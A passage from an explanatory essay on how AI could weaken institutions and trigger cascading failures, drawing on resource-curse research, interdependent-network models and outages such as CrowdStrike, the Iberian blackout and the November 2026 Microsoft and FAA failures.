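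Colombian towns, which receive both local taxes and oil royalties, show the effect on officials. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, found that extra property tax improved public services more than extra royalties did, and interprets this as evidence that taxation improves government. According to the economist Brigitte Castaneda, towns that gained money when a reform redistributed the royalties collected less tax and ended up with no more income overall. But Collazos-Ortiz and Schakel (2024), in *The impact of administrative efficiency on Colombian municipalities' fiscal effort*, found that oil-producing towns with more efficient administrations made more effort to collect taxes, so oil money doesn't always weaken tax collection.

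Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it saved the proceeds in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti offer broader support for the role of institutions, finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not.

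Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison, since both were poor autocracies in the 1970s and later had similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. If they are right, AI could weaken autocrats' motive to share wealth, because automated security forces could remove that fear.

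Elections give democratic governments another motive to act. Governments spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. This is good evidence that voters can protect people who are no longer needed as workers, though today's pensioners also have the support of workers who expect to retire. The oil research mainly explains why autocracies survive, and is much weaker evidence that AI revenue would destroy an established democracy.

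### How weak institutions could become weaker

In the proposed loop, AI-written complaints and fraud overload a regulator, leaving it less time to inspect AI products. More faulty products then stay in use and generate more complaints and fraud. Meanwhile, a government that depends on AI companies for revenue may hesitate to restrict them, and so deny the regulator the staff and legal powers it needs.

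| Link | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI gives courts and agencies more work | Observed, though the best measurements come from American courts |
| Overworked officials regulate AI less well | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
| Weaker regulation of AI creates more work | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
| Automation reduces tax revenue | Likely under current tax rules if wages lose a large share of income, but not yet visible |
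| Revenue from AI makes governments less responsive | Inferred from oil |

No one can calculate a loop gain from this evidence, and institutions are already imposing limits. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court banned a disbarred lawyer from filing documents without a lawyer's help after he allegedly "flooded" a trial court with AI filings (Hill 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Such limits are quick to impose and effective, but broader ones can shut out people with good claims. If a court clears its backlog by hearing fewer people, it also loses some of its capacity to serve the public.

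Governments can reverse most of these losses while voters still have influence. A legislature can change a tax rate within a year, and a court can clear a backlog with more staff or better software, although replacing experienced officials takes longer. If a government lost its motive to act, restoring it would be much harder, because citizens the government no longer needed could demand change only by voting.

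## Whether local failures could spread through connected systems

Most of the feedbacks described so far would take years to do serious damage. A cascading failure, in which one system's breakdown spreads to others that depend on it, can do so in minutes, which makes it the most plausible way for AI to cause a sudden collapse.

### Why complex systems have accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows the last so quickly that a fault can spread before anyone understands it.

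His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light in the control room showed only the electrical signal to the valve, so the operators believed it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make such systems more dangerous, because they add parts that can interact. He also saw a dilemma in running these systems, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to work out what is going on, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central procedure immediately.

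Todd La Porte and other researchers replied to Perrow that air traffic control and aircraft carriers had run for years with very few serious accidents. Perrow's theory is therefore better at explaining why accidents surprise people than at predicting how often they happen.

### Two networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models the mutual dependence between a power grid and a communications network. Power stations need control signals from the communications network, whose computers need electricity from the power stations. Each node (a station or computer) has one partner in the other network and fails if its partner fails. It also fails if it loses its connection to the core, the one large group of connected nodes.

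If some power stations fail at random, their partner computers fail too, which cuts other computers off from the core of the communications network. Those computers then fail, as do their partner stations, and the process repeats until the failures stop or no core remains.

Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the first failure, *k* the average number of links per node, and *P* the share of all nodes left in the core at the end. If the links are random, the equations reduce to

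single network: *P* = *p*(1 − e<sup>−*kP*</sup>)

two dependent networks: *P* = *p*(1 − e<sup>−*kP*</sup>)<sup>2</sup>

The term e<sup>−*kP*</sup> is the probability that none of a node's links leads to the core. The second equation has a square because a node needs a link to the core in both networks.

A single network keeps a core as long as *p* is above 1/*k*, while two dependent networks keep one only if *p* is at least 2.4554/*k*. (The paper's abstract gives 2.445, apparently a misprint.) With four links per node, the single network loses its core when 75 per cent of nodes fail, and the dependent pair when 38.6 per cent do. The table also gives the pair's loop gain, measured for a small extra loss.

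| Nodes that fail at first | Core of a single network | Core of two dependent networks | Loop gain of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% | 0.02 |
| 20% | 76% | 71% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 65% | 56% | 0.13 |
| 38% | 55% | 37% | 0.60 |
| 39% | 54% | 0 | – |
| 60% | 26% | 0 | – |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | – |

As more nodes fail, the single network shrinks smoothly to nothing. The dependent pair still has about 31 per cent of its nodes in the core at the threshold, where the gain reaches 1, but loses all of them if slightly more nodes fail. The gain is only 0.13 when 30 per cent of nodes have failed, so measuring it then would give little warning of the collapse.

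The outcome of a cascade can be hard to predict even while it is under way. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes very close to the threshold for collapse. The core stayed near its critical size for several rounds, then survived in some runs and vanished in others. They also found that hubs, nodes with very many links, protect a single network from random failures but make dependent networks more fragile, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in another network.

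Real infrastructure differs from the model in several ways that make it safer. Planners give important stations extra lines instead of placing links at random. Phone masts have batteries, and a town cut off from the main grid can still have power if it has its own generator. Many nodes also don't depend on another network, a case that *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) examines. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found the same year that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the core shrinks gradually, as in a single network.

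The model also leaves out overload. When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines, which may then overload and fail even though they are still connected. A real grid can therefore go down long before 39 per cent of its parts have failed. The model is good evidence that dependence between systems can turn a gradual breakdown into an abrupt one, but it does not give the threshold for any real country.

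### What AI adds

AI could link separate organisations by giving them a shared component. Schön and colleagues warn that a few leading models and datasets dominate the field. Computing is also concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google selling more than 60 per cent of the world's cloud infrastructure services in 2025. A hospital and its backup supplier might use different AI products without either knowing that both products run on the same model or in the same data centre.

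Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-mode failure, in which a shared weakness brings down several services at once, from propagation, in which one service's failure causes the next one to fail. They point out that simultaneous failures alone don't show that a failure spread.

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI service that fails one day in 100. They lose a total of ten hospital-days of service in every 100 days on average, whether or not they share a supplier. If they have separate suppliers whose failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten lose service on a given day is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If they share a supplier, the chance is 1 in 100, and on that day none of them can send patients to another of the ten with a working service. A large supplier may well be more reliable than ten small ones. If it failed only one day in 1,000, the hospitals would lose a tenth as many days of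 service, but all ten would still lose it at once about every three years.

Using several models may protect less than it seems to. In a 2025 study, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies made them. Those models are now old, but newer ones still learn from much of the same text.

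Errors can also spread from one AI system to another. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, note that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so a mistake can grow along the chain and be hard to trace. For example, a supplier's agent might wrongly predict a shortage. Its customers' agents would order extra stock, and other agents would take those orders as evidence that the shortage was real. People panic-buy too, but automated buyers could empty warehouses before a manager noticed. The paper reviews existing research and doesn't measure how often errors spread this way.

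### Failures that delay their own repair

In Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis, the most dangerous feedback loops are those in which a failure slows down the people trying to fix it. For instance, if communications fail, emergency teams can't coordinate, so repairs take longer and communications stay down. A society may still have the equipment and experts it needs but be unable to get them to the right place. Several safeguards may also depend on the same network, so the number of safeguards is a poor measure of a system's safety.

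AI companies have already had outages of this kind. In December 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software that overloaded the system controlling its servers. Engineers found the cause quickly, but they needed that same control system to remove the software, and the overload kept them from accessing it. ChatGPT and the company's other services were down or impaired for more than four hours.

An outage can lengthen its own repair as backlogs grow and batteries run down. Suppose engineers could repair a system in 10 hours if everything else worked, but each hour of outage adds *d* hours of work. The repair then takes 10/(1 − *d*) hours in total, with *d* acting as the loop gain. That is 20 hours if *d* is 0.5 and 100 hours if it is 0.9. If *d* is 1 or more, the engineers never finish without outside help.

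AI changes both numbers in this formula. In ordinary outages, it can shorten the original 10 hours by finding faults and writing fixes. But if engineers come to rely on it, an outage that also takes down their AI will leave them making repairs much more slowly than they would have before they had it.

### Five large failures

Nobody has yet seen a modern AI model cause a cascade of failures that brought down essential services across a country. The best evidence comes from failures of ordinary software, automated trading and power grids. The figures for these failures come from US regulators, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and Europe's association of grid operators.

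| Event | Scale | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| US flash crash, 6 May 2010 | The Dow Jones share index was down about 9% at its lowest | Most of the sudden fall reversed in about 20 minutes |
| CrowdStrike failure, 19 July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers crashed | About 97% of the affected systems were back after six days |
| Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | Nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power | About 12 hours for Portugal's main grid and 16 for Spain's |
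| Microsoft 365 outage, 12 November 2026 | More than 80% of the affected gateway servers stopped responding | Nearly 24 hours |
| US air traffic network failure, 13 November 2026 | Disruption at 17 of 22 control centres | Just under five hours |

The flash crash had a clear self-reinforcing loop. An investment fund's program was selling $4.1 billion of share futures at a rate set to 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Automated traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. US authorities later also blamed fake orders from a London trader, Navinder Sarao, and researchers still disagree about how much the fund's selling and the fake orders each contributed.

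The CrowdStrike failure was common-mode, meaning that many computers failed from the same cause. The company sent out a faulty update to its security software, which crashed the Windows computers that installed it. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed computers could not start up properly to receive a correction, so technicians had to restart them one by one and delete a file. Some organisations took longer to recover because they had stored the keys to their encrypted computers on servers that had also crashed.

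In Spain, the voltage on the grid rose too high, and power stations disconnected automatically to avoid damage. Some of them had been helping to limit the voltage, so it rose further and more stations disconnected. The Spanish and Portuguese grids failed within about half a minute. Mobile phone networks failed over the next few hours as their batteries ran out.

### The outages of November 2026

Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the outage partly to a defect in a July update that could exhaust a server's processor and memory. Microsoft had tested the update mainly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder. In November, maintenance took nearly 14 per cent of the servers out of use just as the company moved traffic from its Teams service onto the rest. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026),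 the servers would normally have coped with the maintenance and extra traffic, even at the busiest time of day in North America.

When one of Microsoft's servers stopped responding, its traffic moved automatically to the others. This is a sensible safeguard when the other servers have enough spare capacity. If ten servers each run at 80 per cent of capacity and one fails, the other nine rise to 89 per cent. If three fail, the remaining seven would have to run at 114 per cent, so they fail as well. Microsoft's safeguard also exposed each server that received the redirected traffic to the same defect.

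Users' devices made recovery harder because they kept trying to connect. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports that connection attempts rose to as much as 68 per cent above normal, so servers were hit by a surge of requests as soon as they restarted. Engineers call this a metastable failure, one that sustains itself after the original trigger has gone. It is a form of hysteresis, since returning the load to its earlier level would not have restored the service. Microsoft's automatic recovery tools could not handle such a broad failure, and its engineers had to write a new fix. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day.

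The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had a similar flood of data when two sites, in Texas and Arkansas, sent so many connection requests that they destabilised old equipment across the network. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* says that controllers kept some of their radar and radio, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The FAA had not yet found the root cause. The nationwide ground stop was only the second since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

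In the following days, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency also had outages. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, that the government and the companies had no evidence that the week's outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

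There was one indirect link to AI. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, and organisations rushed to patch them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, did not come back up after the patching. The NSA said the cause was routine maintenance.

This could become its own feedback loop. As AI finds more flaws, organisations have to install more patches with less time to test them, and each patch may cause an outage or introduce a new flaw. The first step has happened, and Clayton's account is evidence for the second. Nobody has shown that patches create problems as fast as they remove them. If they remove more than they create, as one would expect, the gain is below 1 and the software gradually becomes safer.

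### Why these failures ended

The flash crash stopped after an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, because the pause gave buyers time to return. A pause works well in a market, where waiting does little harm. The FAA could also pause air traffic by keeping aircraft on the ground, but a power grid or an intensive care unit cannot be paused safely.

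The air traffic system stabilised once the FAA's contractor had isolated the two sites. In the Iberian blackout, automatic equipment cut the lines to France, so the failure hardly spread beyond the peninsula. The CrowdStrike update affected less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers and no Apple computers, so most organisations could keep operating.

France and Morocco, which had escaped the failure, then sent electricity to Spain, which let operators restart the grid from both ends. Elsewhere, operators used hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, a process called a black start, and reconnected one area at a time. The connections that can spread a failure also help with recovery, so a country that cut them permanently would be less exposed to its neighbours' failures but would take longer to recover from its own.

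People could also do the work without the failed system, or at least repair it by hand. Controllers guided aircraft over the radios that still worked, and technicians walked from one crashed computer to the next. This protection would be weaker if staff had lost the skills to work manually.

The Spanish power stations helped to spread the blackout by disconnecting themselves, but doing so also protected them from damage, so they could restart that night. A failure that wrecked large transformers would be much worse, because a replacement can take two years or more to arrive. Whether AI-run controls could cause such damage depends partly on whether operators keep simple protective switches that no software can override.

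### What would remove these protections

Suppose the same AI model ran power grids, phone networks and hospitals in most countries, and a fault appeared everywhere on the same day. There would be no unaffected region to send help. Engineers might need the failed model to diagnose the fault, and they would have no working system on which to test a fix safely. Each of these problems has occurred on a small scale, but never all together, and as of late 2026 no economy depended on AI to that extent.

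The harm from a shutdown would depend on how long it lasted compared with reserves of power and food. Phone masts have batteries for a few hours, hospitals often have generator fuel for a few days, and supermarkets hold perhaps a week of food. All the failures in the table ended before most of these reserves ran out. A three-week blackout would exhaust these reserves one after another, leaving repair crews short of fuel, food and working phones. People would probably still restart much of the system, but many people could die before then.

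Several cheap measures would make local failures less likely to spread. A company can send each update to 1 per cent of its customers first, which might have limited the CrowdStrike failure to about 85,000 computers. CrowdStrike adopted gradual releases afterwards. Devices can wait a random time before they try to reconnect, and wait longer after each failed attempt. Operators can rehearse a black start (restarting after a total shutdown), and keep repair tools and an older AI model on computers that don't depend on the main service.

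Releasing software updates gradually conflicts with the need to fix dangerous flaws quickly. If attackers can use AI to exploit a flaw within hours, the last customers to receive the fix are exposed while they wait. The supplier then has to choose between a small chance of breaking every system at once and a larger chance that attackers will break into some of them. Speed may be the better choice for ordinary office software, but it is harder to justify for power grids and hospitals because a single bad update could disable the backup along with the main system.
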